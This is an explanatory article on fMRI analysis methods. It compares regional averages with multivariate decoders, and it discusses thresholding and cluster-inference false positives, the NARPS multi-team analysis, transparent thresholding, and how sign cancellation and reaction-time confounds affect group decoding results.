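| 75 | 25 | 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| 60 | 40 | 1.8 | 58% | 75% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 75% |

The two accuracies are equal when about 83 of the 100 units prefer the same condition, and averaging is more accurate when more of them do. The thalamus and cerebellum may be real examples. Pamplona and colleagues detected an effect of finger movement there only with their univariate test. A weak response of the same sign across each region could produce that result, although they did not test this explanation.

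The amount of data, as well as the signs, affects whether a decoder's extra flexibility does more good than harm. In *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a regional average, which gives every location equal weight, with a decoder, which can choose the weights that best separate the conditions. Their 27 participants did a Stroop task, naming the colour of the letters in a word such as GREEN printed in blue. With six sessions of at least 216 trials per person, the decoder gave more precise estimates of how stable each person's brain response was over several months. They attribute the improvement to the decoder suppressing trial-to-trial noise.

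Signs matter for ordinary brain maps as well as for regional averages, because researchers usually smooth fMRI data before testing each voxel. Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, typically using a bell-shaped curve 4 to 8 millimetres wide, according to Kriegeskorte and Bandettini. If all 100 units prefer faces, averaging each unit with 15 neighbours would raise its expected t from 0.9 to 3.6, enough for about half of them to pass. If neighbouring units have opposite preferences, smoothing removes the differences the researcher hopes to find.

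Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012), in *What Makes a Pattern?*, demonstrated this with simulated scans. They created a 12 × 12 grid of voxels, put a signal that alternated between two states inside a circle with a three-voxel radius, and smoothed the result to imitate real fMRI. They then compared voxel-by-voxel t-tests with searchlight decoders that used each voxel and its four nearest neighbours.

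When every voxel in the circle changed in the same direction, all the methods identified most of the circle. The decoders also marked voxels just outside it, where smoothing had spread a little of the signal. When Kragel and colleagues reversed the sign in a random half of the voxels, the t-tests missed most of the circle, while the decoders still found it. A two-sided t-test on a single voxel can detect an effect in either direction, so the t-tests probably missed them because smoothing had already mixed the opposite responses.

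Kriegeskorte and Bandettini give a similar illustration with an invented region of 113 voxels. The region's average activity hardly differs between the two conditions, and no voxel shows a significant difference, even without correction for multiple tests. Yet the two patterns differ at p < 0.05 in a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests all the voxels jointly. Because the data are invented, the example shows only that such a result is possible.

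Mixed signs also occur in real cortex. Primary visual cortex has alternating stripes, each 0.5 to 1 millimetre wide, that respond mainly to one eye or the other. Cheng and colleagues scanned them with voxels 0.47 millimetres across. Stimulating either eye activated largely the same voxels, but subtracting one image from the other revealed the stripes. Averaging over the whole area would probably have hidden most of that difference, because stripes with opposite preferences lie side by side.

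### Information without a difference in means

The formula for D² misses information that doesn't change any unit's average response. Suppose two units can each be high or low, and they match in condition A but differ in condition B. If each unit is high half the time in both conditions, its average response is the same in both, so a univariate test finds no difference. The differences in δ are all zero, and so is D. But comparing the two units reveals the condition every time.

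This is the exclusive-or problem. On a graph with one unit on each axis, the four combinations form the corners of a square, and each condition occupies two opposite corners, so no straight line separates the conditions. A line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four combinations correctly, but the usual ways of training a linear decoder don't find it because the two conditions have the same means. A nonlinear decoder can learn to tell the conditions apart by whether the units match.

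Kragel and colleagues included a related code in their simulations. In one state, two groups of voxels always had opposite signs, but which group was positive kept changing. In the other state, neither group was active. Only the nonlinear decoder located the signal. They also reviewed 115 fMRI decoding studies and found that 110 used linear decoders and 16 used nonlinear ones, with 11 using both. Most of this research could therefore have missed such a code, though the simulation does not show how often real voxels contain one.

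A decoder can also succeed when two conditions differ only in variability. Hebart and Baker describe a voxel whose average response is the same in two conditions but varies more in one of them. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 in condition A and 2 in condition B. A decoder that predicts B whenever the response is more than 1.4 above the shared mean will be right on about 92 percent of A trials and 24 percent of B trials. Its overall accuracy is 58 percent, even though there is no difference in means for a test to detect.

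This kind of success is harder to interpret. The brain may really respond more variably in one condition, but Hebart and Baker point out that head movement, breathing and heartbeat also affect variability. The design of the experiment can also create a difference. If a researcher estimates the response to one condition from fewer trials, those estimates will be noisier, and a decoder may distinguish them from the more precise ones even when the underlying responses are identical.

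### Does a successful decoder imply a complex code?

A successful decoder with a blank map does not by itself show that the region has a multidimensional code, one in which the units together represent several properties. For example, a region might represent both the loudness and pitch of a sound, with some voxels more sensitive to loudness and others to pitch. A one-dimensional code would represent only loudness, though some voxels could respond to it more strongly than others.

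In *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?*, Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014) found in simulations that decoding can succeed even when every voxel encodes the same single variable linearly, as long as the voxels differ in their sensitivity to it. They conclude that a difference between decoding and univariate results does not reveal the dimensionality of the code.

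The formula shows why. Suppose 100 voxels respond only to loudness, and bᵢ is the difference between voxel i's responses to a loud and a quiet sound, in standard deviations of noise. With independent noise,

D² = 100 × (mean of b)² + 100 × (variance of b).

The regional average depends only on the mean of b. If that mean is zero and the variance is 0.04, the regional average contains no information about loudness, while an ideal decoder is right 84 percent of the time. The half-positive, half-negative region in the earlier table is an example.

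Comparing only two conditions cannot show how many dimensions a representation has. The comparison produces two average patterns, and two points always lie on a single line, so the averages differ along one dimension regardless of the number of voxels or the decoder's accuracy. With five conditions, the averages can differ along at most four dimensions.

The 2014 simulations, which Poldrack co-authored, weaken Jimura and Poldrack's suggestion that decoding detected distributed codes in their gambling study. The strengths of the univariate and decoding effects were often uncorrelated in that study, but this could happen without any multidimensional code if regions vary in the average sensitivity of their voxels and, independently, in how much that sensitivity varies. Davis and colleagues also point out that people differ in their overall level of activation, which can weaken a univariate group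 test but has little effect on many decoding tests.

The variation in sensitivity that these simulations require is ordinary. In *fMRI*, a blog post about the paper, Neuroskeptic says it exists in every fMRI experiment, since without it the brain would be one homogeneous lump. Davis and colleagues, quoted in the post, argue similarly that a significant decoding result may only confirm that an effect varies between voxels, which most univariate analyses already assume.

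Some researchers try to isolate a more complex code by subtracting the region's average activity from each pattern before decoding. Hebart and Baker explain that this removes a shared response completely only if all the voxels are equally sensitive. Suppose that 50 of the 100 units prefer faces by 0.1 standard deviations and the other 50 by 0.3. Subtracting the average leaves differences of −0.1 in the first group and +0.1 in the second. D² is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so an ideal decoder is still right 69 percent of the time, even though all the units prefer faces and a single dimension is enough to explain their responses.

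They consider two other ways of removing the "univariate response". The first subtracts the difference between conditions from each voxel separately, which would remove every difference in means and leave only variability to decode. The second averages the pattern across conditions, scales it to fit each condition, and subtracts it. This allows voxels to differ in sensitivity, but it works only if the shared pattern fully explains the response. A few voxels that respond strongly to everything would violate that assumption.

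Davis and colleagues recommend testing dimensionality directly. *A multivariate method to determine the dimensionality of neural representation* (Diedrichsen, Wiestler and Ejaz, 2013) proposes training a series of decoders, each limited to the few most important dimensions of the patterns, and using held-out data to find the number of dimensions that fits best. *Estimating the functional dimensionality of neural representations* (2018) describes a method that breaks the patterns down into components and uses cross-validation to estimate how many are reliable. The paper tests the method on simulated data with a known number of dimensions before applying it to three published fMRI datasets. Lustig's teaching slides, *MVPA caveats*, recommend specifying the suspected dimensions in advance and checking whether including both improves accuracy. In the sound example, that would mean comparing a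 model of loudness and pitch with a model of loudness alone.

### Which differences between the methods matter?

A researcher who switches from a contrast map to a decoder changes several things at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a different result. Hebart and Baker separate six of these changes:

| What changes | Usual univariate analysis | Usual decoding analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units analyzed together | One | Many |
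| Signs of responses within a region | Neighbouring voxels should respond in the same direction | Increases and decreases can be mixed |
| Treatment of the direction of an effect | More activity and less activity have different meanings | Only the ability to tell the conditions apart matters |
| Direction of prediction | From condition to brain data | From brain data to condition |
| Source of the estimate | All the available data | Predictions on held-out data |
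| Interpretation | Activation | Information |

In their view, decoding's claimed advantages require only the first and last of these. Analyzing units jointly makes the method more sensitive. Combining joint analysis with an information-based view also makes it more specific, by which they mean better able to identify what a widely distributed pattern represents. The other four are by-products of the particular methods researchers tend to use.

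The examples above support much of this argument. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini's analysis of variance detects a difference that no single voxel shows, even though it predicts the brain data from the condition and uses no held-out data. That result therefore doesn't depend on the direction of prediction or on held-out data. When all 100 units prefer faces, averaging them also makes the analysis far more sensitive, without mixing signs or ignoring the direction of the effect.

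Mixed signs, the second row of the table, matter more than the word "by-product" might suggest. Hebart and Baker are right that they are not strictly necessary, since joint analysis can improve sensitivity without them. But when half of the units prefer faces and half prefer houses, an analysis that requires all units to respond in the same direction will miss the effect however many units it combines. Researchers who compare a regional average with a decoder are often testing for mixed signs, even when they describe the comparison as univariate against multivariate.

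## How much does a map depend on its threshold?

The test behind a brain map gives every voxel a value, such as t, and these values usually change gradually from one voxel to the next. The cut-off turns them into coloured areas with sharp edges. Suppose t is 6 at the centre of a responsive area and falls off in a bell shape, reaching half that value 7 millimetres out. With a cut-off of 3, the map shows a ball with a radius of 7 millimetres. With a cut-off of 5, the radius shrinks to 3.6 millimetres and the volume to less than a seventh, although nothing in the tissue changes at either edge.

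The cut-off can also change how many active areas a map seems to show. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) explains that a low cut-off may merge regions with different functions into a single patch, while a high one may miss active regions.

### Two equal regions

Suppose two regions respond to faces equally strongly. A researcher scans 20 people, and in each region the true average difference between faces and houses is 0.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is across people, not trials. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of this size large. The noise in the two regions is independent. The researcher tests each region at p < 0.001, two-sided, which requires a t of 3.88 with 20 people.

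The expected t is roughly 0.8 × √20, or 3.6, which is just short of the cut-off. Each region therefore passes in only about 42 percent of such studies. The most common outcome is a map with exactly one of the two regions on it:

| People scanned | Each region passes | Both appear | Exactly one appears | Neither appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 42% | 17% | 49% | 34% |
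| 30 | 75% | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

A significant response in one region but not in another doesn't show that the regions differ, because the difference needs its own test. Suppose a researcher measures 20 volunteers' responses to faces and finds a t of 4.0 in region A and 3.5 in region B. The p values are 0.0008 and 0.0024, so only A appears on the map, and the researcher might report that A responds to faces and B does not. To compare the regions, the researcher subtracts B's response from A's in each person and tests whether the 20 differences average zero. If the responses vary equally in both regions and are uncorrelated, the t for the difference is (4.0 − 3.5)/√2, or 0.35, and p is about 0.73, so the data provide no evidence that the regions differ.

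Over many studies of these two regions, a direct test at the 5 percent level would wrongly report a difference in 5 percent of studies, while reading the difference off the map would be wrong in 49 percent. The same error can occur whenever people compare lists of significant units, including lists of artificial neurons that pass a selectivity cut-off.

The threshold also makes the effects on the map look larger than they are. With 20 people, a region passes only if its observed effect is at least 0.87 standard deviations. The true effect is 0.8, so the map overestimates the effect in every region that passes.

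Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, give a real example of an apparent difference between regions from a flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol and ignore those on either side. In one slice of the brain, the thresholded map showed a single cluster in the right intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, as if only the right hemisphere took part. When they also displayed the weaker results, the left side showed a similar but smaller response. They then made three other sets of results that would produce the same thresholded map. In one, the left side responded in the opposite direction; in another, only the right side responded; and the third looked like noise or an artefact.

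### How a correction chooses the cut-off

A cut-off of p < 0.001 may suit two regions chosen in advance, but it is too lenient for a whole brain. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, early fMRI studies commonly used it at every voxel. With 100,000 voxels, up to about 100 would pass by chance.

The crudest voxelwise familywise correction divides the significance level by the number of voxels. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls this far too conservative because it treats voxels as independent. Neighbouring voxels share signal, especially after smoothing. Random field theory, the usual alternative, uses the smoothness of the image to estimate how high the highest peak in noise is likely to be. Smoother images have fewer independent chances to produce a high peak, so the cut-off can be lower. For example, a brain contains about 50,000 voxels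 that are 3 millimetres across. If the images are as smooth as a Gaussian filter 8 millimetres wide would make them, the theory works with blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 millimetres. Each block holds about 19 voxels, so the brain contains only about 2,600 blocks.

False discovery rate correction adapts the cut-off to the data, so whether a voxel appears on the map depends partly on how much of the rest of the brain responds. For a rate of 5 percent in 100,000 voxels, the software finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p value is at most 0.05 × k/100,000, and it displays the k voxels with the smallest p values. If 2,000 voxels qualify in one study, the cut-off is 0.001. If only 20 qualify in another, it is 0.00001. A voxel with a p value of 0.0005 would appear on the first map but not the second, even if its own recordings were identical in the two studies.

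Cluster-based correction uses two cut-offs. The first, the cluster-defining threshold, selects voxels that pass a fixed level, such as p < 0.001, and the software groups adjacent ones into clusters. The second is a minimum cluster size, chosen so that noise would rarely produce a cluster that large. The method helps detect weak responses spread over a wide area, but locates them less precisely. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* points out that a significant cluster implies only that some of its voxels are active. If a cluster covers the fusiform face area and the cortex next to it, the test has not shown that either part in particular responds.

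### False positives in cluster inference

The minimum cluster size is right only if the software correctly estimates how large a cluster noise can produce. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this in *Cluster failure* (2016) for three widely used software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of healthy people at rest, invented a schedule of tasks, and analysed the scans as if the people had performed them, so any group effect was a false positive. They ran 3 million such group analyses. With familywise correction at 5 percent, a sound method should find a significant result anywhere in the brain in only 5 percent of them.

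Voxelwise correction kept false positives within the nominal 5 percent rate and was if anything too strict. Cluster-based correction exceeded that rate. An earlier version of the *Cluster failure* paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reports false positive rates of up to 60 percent with a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01. Nichols wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that the rates were much better with p = 0.001 but almost always above 5 percent. He added that P10, an informal rule combining p < 0.001 with a minimum of ten voxels, has an error rate well above 50 percent.

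Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, trace the failure to two assumptions of the standard calculation. The first is that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the curve has a much longer tail, so noise can form larger clusters than the calculation predicts. The second is that smoothness is the same throughout the brain, when it varies from place to place.

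A permutation test avoids both assumptions by making its own noise maps. To compare two groups, the software randomly reassigns people to the groups many times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the real map is significant only if it is larger than about 95 percent of the recorded clusters. The test gave the right error rate in all the two-group comparisons. It sometimes failed with a single group, where the software randomly reverses the signs of people's results instead.

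The paper's original wording implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies, and the press repeated the number. Nichols regretted it. The journal at first declined to print an erratum because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, then published the *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016). Nichols estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster inference, about 3,500 of them with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests at all. That estimate draws on a survey of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, 41 percent of which reported no formal correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites the same survey. Nichols did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a very strong effect would survive a better test, though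 a weak one might be noise.

Critics disputed how general the failure was. Flandin and Friston argued in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster inference fails only with a low cluster-defining threshold, which was already well known. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, noted that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which software resamples the images, a setting the original paper did not discuss. Flandin and Friston also objected that the analysis assigned every participant the same invented schedule. If participants' brains happened to respond similarly at the same moments, the "false" positives would have a real cause.

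Eklund and colleagues answered the last objection with new schedules that had two pretend tasks and longer rests. In one version, the order and timing varied from person to person. The error rates did not fall, and if anything, randomising the schedule made them slightly worse. In one of the three datasets, all the standard methods still performed poorly at the strict threshold of 0.001, which also counts against Flandin and Friston's "only".

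A stricter final significance level also helps less than one would hope. Moving from 5 percent to 1 percent should cut false positives by 80 percent, but in 18,000 group analyses with one of the standard methods, it cut them by only 31 percent.

### Responses almost everywhere

A strict correction, by contrast, hides real responses. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) showed how many there may be by scanning three people who each performed the same task 500 times. A typical study has around 20 people who perform a task a few dozen times each, according to Discover. Averaging 500 repetitions instead of 25 reduces the noise by a factor of √20, so an effect with an expected t of 1 in the shorter experiment would have an expected t of about 4.5 in the longer one.

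The abstract on NIMH's *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics* page reports signal changes that followed the timing of a task in over 95 percent of the brain. The task combined simple visual stimulation with a test of attention. The shape of the response differed between regions. When the researchers grouped voxels by response shape, the groups were symmetrical across the hemispheres and similar from person to person, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. The researchers attribute the sparseness of ordinary maps to high noise and overly strict assumptions about the response, rather than to localised brain function.

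Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues also found responses in nearly the whole brain, using data from 1,326 people instead of three. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* also reports significant changes in nearly all regions for every task, including regions with no expected role. The strongest changes were still in the expected places, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks.

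A response this widespread may not represent the stimulus everywhere it appears. Almost any voxel could help a decoder tell whether the person was doing the task, so it carries information in the information-based sense, but about a very broad distinction. Someone who starts a task may also become more alert, move their eyes and breathe differently, and each of these can affect the BOLD signal. The last study found no such rhythm in people at rest, which makes a rhythm in the scanner an unlikely cause but does not rule out changes in the body that follow the task. White matter, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect neurons, also responded, and this fits poorly with the idea that every responding voxel represents the stimulus.

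In Pohl and colleagues' terms, these voxels are sensitive to the task, but nobody has shown that they are specific to it or that the brain uses their responses. A voxel whose response differs between task and rest might respond identically to faces and houses.

These results are a problem for significance maps in general. If nearly every voxel responds a little, a large enough experiment will colour nearly the whole brain, and the map will no longer locate anything. One remedy is to colour only the voxels whose response exceeds some minimum size, say 0.2 percent of the baseline signal. That cut-off would be arbitrary too, but it would apply to the response itself, so more data would make the map more accurate without steadily enlarging the coloured area.

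### Do weak tests make effects look local?

Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that testing voxels one by one has shaped what neuroscientists believe about the brain. As researchers usually apply them, these tests detect only the strongest and simplest part of a widespread signal. Researchers then target the regions where they detect it in the next study, analyse them with similar methods, and become more confident that the function is local.

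If the two-region example is extended to ten regions, each with the same true effect of 0.8 standard deviations, a study of 20 people would show about four of the regions on average. A second such study would also show about four, but on average fewer than two would be on both maps. Readers might conclude that the effect was local and hard to replicate, even though all ten regions had the same true effect in both studies.

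But a sparse map is also compatible with real specialisation. Suppose that one of the ten regions has an effect of 1.5 standard deviations and the other nine have effects of 0.5. The strong region would appear in about 99 percent of studies and each weak one in about 9 percent, so the strong region would appear alone in more than 40 percent of studies. Such a map would correctly identify the region that responds most but miss the weaker responses in the other nine. Low power can therefore make activity look more localised than it is, but this does not show that the regions below the cut-off matter as much as those above it. Determining whether they do requires estimates of effect size in every region.

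Noble and colleagues argue from existing research rather than a new experiment. They do not claim that all brain tissue is interchangeable, and they expect more specialised circuits for basic sensory processes and fast automatic reactions. They also credit the localising approach with progress on movement and language. They recommend multivariate models because they have more statistical power, but a searchlight map also needs a threshold, so decoding doesn't remove the problem.

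### Seventy teams and one dataset

In the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave the same brain scans to 70 teams, so the teams could not disagree because they had scanned different people. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Each team chose its own methods and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular region showed significant activity related to some feature of the gambles.

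The teams disagreed considerably on most of the nine questions, and their thresholded maps overlapped little. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the unthresholded maps of a large group of teams were strongly and positively correlated. Taylor and colleagues complain that people cite the study almost entirely for the disagreement. In their view, the teams mostly found the same spatial pattern at different strengths, and thresholding turned those differences in strength into yes-or-no results.

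Two perfectly correlated maps can disagree about which regions are significant. Suppose one team's t values are all 20 percent lower than another's, perhaps because it smoothed the data less. A region with a t of 3.6 in one map then has a t of about 2.9 in the other, so with a cut-off of 3, only one team reports it as significant.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with maps from nine of the teams for one question, cut off at a threshold of 3. Three of the maps were nearly empty or had only scattered patches. Restoring the weaker values showed that two of these had meaningful patterns that the threshold had hidden, while the third had uniformly low values and did differ from the rest. Their 2023 reanalysis of all the teams and questions had already found mostly similar maps and a few outliers.

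The high correlations between the teams' maps show that the analysis methods preserve much the same pattern, but they can't show that the pattern would recur in other people. All the teams analysed recordings from the same people, so any accidental pattern in those recordings would appear in every team's map and raise the correlations. Correlation also ignores overall strength, which is what the teams disagreed about, so high correlations don't establish whether a region's response is large enough to matter.

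*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) combines the unthresholded maps of 55 of the 70 teams, using methods designed for results from the same data. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat each map as independent evidence and count the same people many times. The approach assumes all analyses are valid, which may not hold for the outliers. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published maps from 24 typical analysis procedures applied to 1,080 people, including results for 1,000 groups of 50. They describe the root causes of variation between analyses as an open question, which a dataset this large may help to answer.

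### Showing the results below the cut-off

Taylor and colleagues propose a different way to draw the map, which they call transparent thresholding and credit to a 2012 paper by Allen, Erhardt and Calhoun. Regions that pass the threshold appear in full colour with an outline, and everything else remains visible but fades as the evidence weakens. Taylor and colleagues also recommend using colour to show the estimated size of the effect, such as the percentage change in the BOLD signal, and using the test statistic only to set the outline and the fading. A reader can then distinguish a large, uncertain response from a tiny one measured precisely.

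An unthresholded map is also less sensitive to small changes in the data. Taylor and colleagues repeated a group analysis of the gambling recordings, starting with 47 people and removing one at a time. In one step the number of significant clusters fell by 25 percent, and in another it rose by 18 percent. One cluster in the left parietal lobe disappeared and then came back. The unthresholded maps hardly changed, and they stayed similar even with only 17 people. Some of that stability arises because successive groups shared all but one person, which also makes the jumps in the number of clusters more striking.

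Taylor and colleagues answer several objections that researchers have raised to showing results below the threshold. One objection is that a strict cut-off is rigorous and that reporting anything else will fill the literature with false positives. They reply that the outlines mark exactly the same regions as before, and that it is arbitrary to hide a cluster with a corrected error rate of 5.01 percent while displaying one at 5 percent. Another objection is that a common standard makes studies comparable. They answer that reaching the same p value requires a larger effect in a small or noisy study than in a large or clean one. To clinicians who want definite regions, they say that removing everything else from the map already makes part of the clinical decision.

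The case for strict thresholds is stronger than these exchanges suggest. Smoothing turns random variation into rounded patches about the same size as real responses, so noise looks like activity. Taylor and colleagues expect readers to recognise noise by its lack of anatomical structure. They scanned a salmon, following a well-known demonstration in which a dead salmon showed "active" voxels until the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The faint results in their scan were scattered without regard to the fish's anatomy, which would warn a reader not to trust any cluster among them.

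Noise in human scans can be much more convincing. When Eklund and colleagues mapped their false positives, large clusters appeared more often in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain. They also found many artefacts that were similar across people. Such a faint pattern could look anatomical and recur across studies, so judging a map by eye is less reliable than testing it statistically.

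A cut-off chosen in advance also limits what researchers can claim after they have seen the data. Transparent thresholding keeps that limit only if researchers do not present a faded, below-threshold region as a finding. Taylor and colleagues believe the method reduces the temptation to adjust an analysis until a favoured region passes the threshold, since the region is visible either way. That is plausible, but they do not test whether researchers behave differently when they use it.

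Researchers can control false positives and still show complete results. Nichols, who helped expose the errors in cluster inference, also co-wrote *Go Figure*. In his 2016 post, he called it shameful that the field had spent 25 years publishing only pictures and tables of peaks, and he was already pressing journals to make sharing full statistical maps standard.

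## Why can an effect found in individuals vanish from the group map?

A group map can be blank, even without a threshold, at a place where every participant's brain responds differently to the two conditions. This can happen because of how researchers combine results from different people.

In the usual group analysis, the researcher estimates the contrast β_A − β_B at a voxel in each person, then tests whether the average contrast differs from zero. The contrast is positive in someone who responds more to A and negative in someone who responds more to B, so opposite effects cancel in the average. In the usual group decoding analysis, the researcher trains and tests a separate decoder for each person, then tests whether the average held-out accuracy is above chance. Each person's accuracy doesn't depend on which condition evokes the larger response, so people with opposite effects can both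 raise the average.

### Twenty people who disagree

Suppose 20 people each see 100 trials of A and 100 of B. In ten people, one voxel responds more to A than to B by half a standard deviation of its trial-to-trial noise. In the other ten, it responds more to B by the same amount. The effect is clear within each person, with an expected t of about 3.5, and a decoder using only this voxel is right on about 60 percent of trials.

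The mean contrast is (10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5)/20 = 0, so the group map shows no effect there. The 20 decoding accuracies average 60 percent, and a t-test of that average against 50 percent gives a t of about 13.

| People who respond more to A | People who respond more to B | Mean contrast | Expected t for the mean contrast | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 15.8 | 60% |
| 17 | 3 | 0.35 | 4.0 | 60% |
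| 15 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

With 20 people, a voxel needs a t of 3.88 to pass p < 0.001, so about 17 of them have to show the effect there before the voxel is likely to appear on the map. The decoding result is the same in every row.

Effects with opposite signs in different people can cancel in the group average, even at a single voxel, much as voxels with opposite preferences can cancel within one person. Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2017), in *What's in a pattern?*, point out that whether a test uses the sign of an effect is a separate choice from how many voxels it includes. A researcher could ignore the sign in a single-voxel test, for example by averaging the absolute sizes of people's contrasts. Few do, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a voxel's activity to rise in half of the participants and fall in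 the rest. Most researchers who moved from contrasts to decoders adopted this unsigned definition of an effect without discussing it.

### Difficulty and reaction time

In the example, a person's responses to A and B could differ for any reason. To illustrate the problem, Neuroskeptic describes people in a scanner who imagine apples and bananas. Some of them ate an apple that morning and find apples easier to imagine, while others ate a banana and find bananas easier. Any brain area that responds more strongly to harder tasks will then distinguish apples from bananas within each person, although it may have nothing to do with fruit. Averaged over everyone, the two tasks are equally difficult, so the researcher has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

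Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argued that group decoding undermines a standard principle of experimental design. Researchers often cannot remove a nuisance from each person's data, so they balance it across people. For example, half the participants might do task A first and half do it second, so that tiredness affects both tasks equally on average. The nuisance effects have opposite signs in the two halves and cancel in the mean contrast, but they add up in the decoding accuracies because an effect of either sign can raise a person's accuracy.

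Todd and colleagues showed this with scans of people following different rules for responding to stimuli. The researchers found no difference between the rules in the univariate group test. Decoding seemed to reveal rule representations in regions of prefrontal cortex, as several earlier studies had reported. Individual participants responded faster with one rule, but which rule varied between participants, so reaction times did not differ at the group level. When the researchers controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared.

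Reaction time is a plausible cause in that part of the brain. *Reading reshapes stimulus selectivity in the visual word form area* reports that, during a task with words, the BOLD signal on single trials correlated with reaction time in several left frontal and parietal regions. The simplest explanation it offers is time on task, meaning that if neurons stay active for longer, the slow blood response builds up to a higher level. Few researchers used to account for reaction time. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (2009) cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies in which only 9 percent had explicitly modelled it.

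According to Neuroskeptic, Todd and colleagues objected only to concluding that a region represents a particular kind of information, not to saying that its activity predicts a behaviour. The prefrontal patterns did predict the rule, but perhaps only because they reflected how long the person took.

### Removing a confound

Todd and colleagues proposed linear regression as a remedy. The researcher estimates how much each voxel's response rises with reaction time and subtracts that part before decoding. If the voxel responded only to time on task, and the relationship is roughly linear, nothing that distinguishes the rules should remain.

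Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with their own data. They compared two ways of removing reaction time and found that it had a negligible effect on rule decoding with either method. They accepted that decoding trades specificity for sensitivity, since any difference between the conditions can drive it, but did not think this justified returning to a less sensitive method. The effect of reaction time differed between the two datasets, so neither settles what drove the earlier rule-decoding results.

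A decoding result that disappears after correcting for reaction time is also ambiguous. Suppose a person's prefrontal cortex represents one rule less distinctly than the other, which makes the person slower to apply it. Removing everything that correlates with reaction time will then remove some of the signal the researcher wanted to find.

The correction can also introduce error. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two common methods by predicting sex from structural brain scans while controlling for brain size. Men's brains are about 15 percent larger on average. Selecting a subset of people in which the sexes had similar brain sizes made accuracy too high, because this tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset made accuracy too low, and in some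 simulations accuracy fell significantly below chance.

In the extreme case where a confound tracks the labels very closely, regressing it out of all the data leaves each unit with almost no average difference between the conditions. Any unit that still responds a little more to A in the training data must respond a little more to B in the test data, so the decoder learns a rule that tends to be wrong. Snoek and colleagues found that this bias disappeared when they repeated the regression within every fold of the cross-validation. A researcher who regresses out the confound before decoding could therefore lose a real effect and wrongly conclude that the confound explained it.

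Another approach is to test whether the confound can be decoded. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people responded more slowly when they judged themselves than when they judged someone else. A decoder using medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the two kinds of block with 63.1 percent accuracy. The same analysis distinguished blocks with short reaction times from blocks with long ones with only 51.7 percent accuracy, which was not significantly above chance. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain the first result, as long as the short and long blocks differed in reaction time by at least as much as the two tasks did.

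### Putting the sign back

If decoding finds more than a contrast map because it ignores the sign of an effect, a multivariate analysis that keeps the sign should lose some of those findings. Gilron and colleagues tested this with brain recordings from 20 people who heard 20 blocks of human voices and 20 blocks of other sounds. They ran two multivariate analyses on neighbourhoods of 27 voxels across the brain.

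The non-directional analysis measured how far apart the two patterns were in each person and averaged these distances. The directional analysis averaged the lists of 27 signed voxel contrasts across people and tested whether the average list differed from zero. An effect passes the directional test only if people share a pattern to some extent.

| Method | Non-directional locations | Directional locations | Found by both | Share of the non-directional result also found directionally |
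|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate tests | 1,331 | 1,376 | 658 | 49% |
| Decoders | 441 | 271 | 147 | 33% |

Gilron and colleagues trained the directional decoder on some people and tested it on others. Both kinds of multivariate test detected effects in the primary auditory cortex on both sides of the brain. The non-directional test also detected them in the amygdala on both sides, while the directional test detected them in parts of the parietal lobe. Gilron and colleagues suggest that the change from signed to unsigned effects may help explain why univariate and decoding maps agreed so poorly in studies such as Jimura and Poldrack's.

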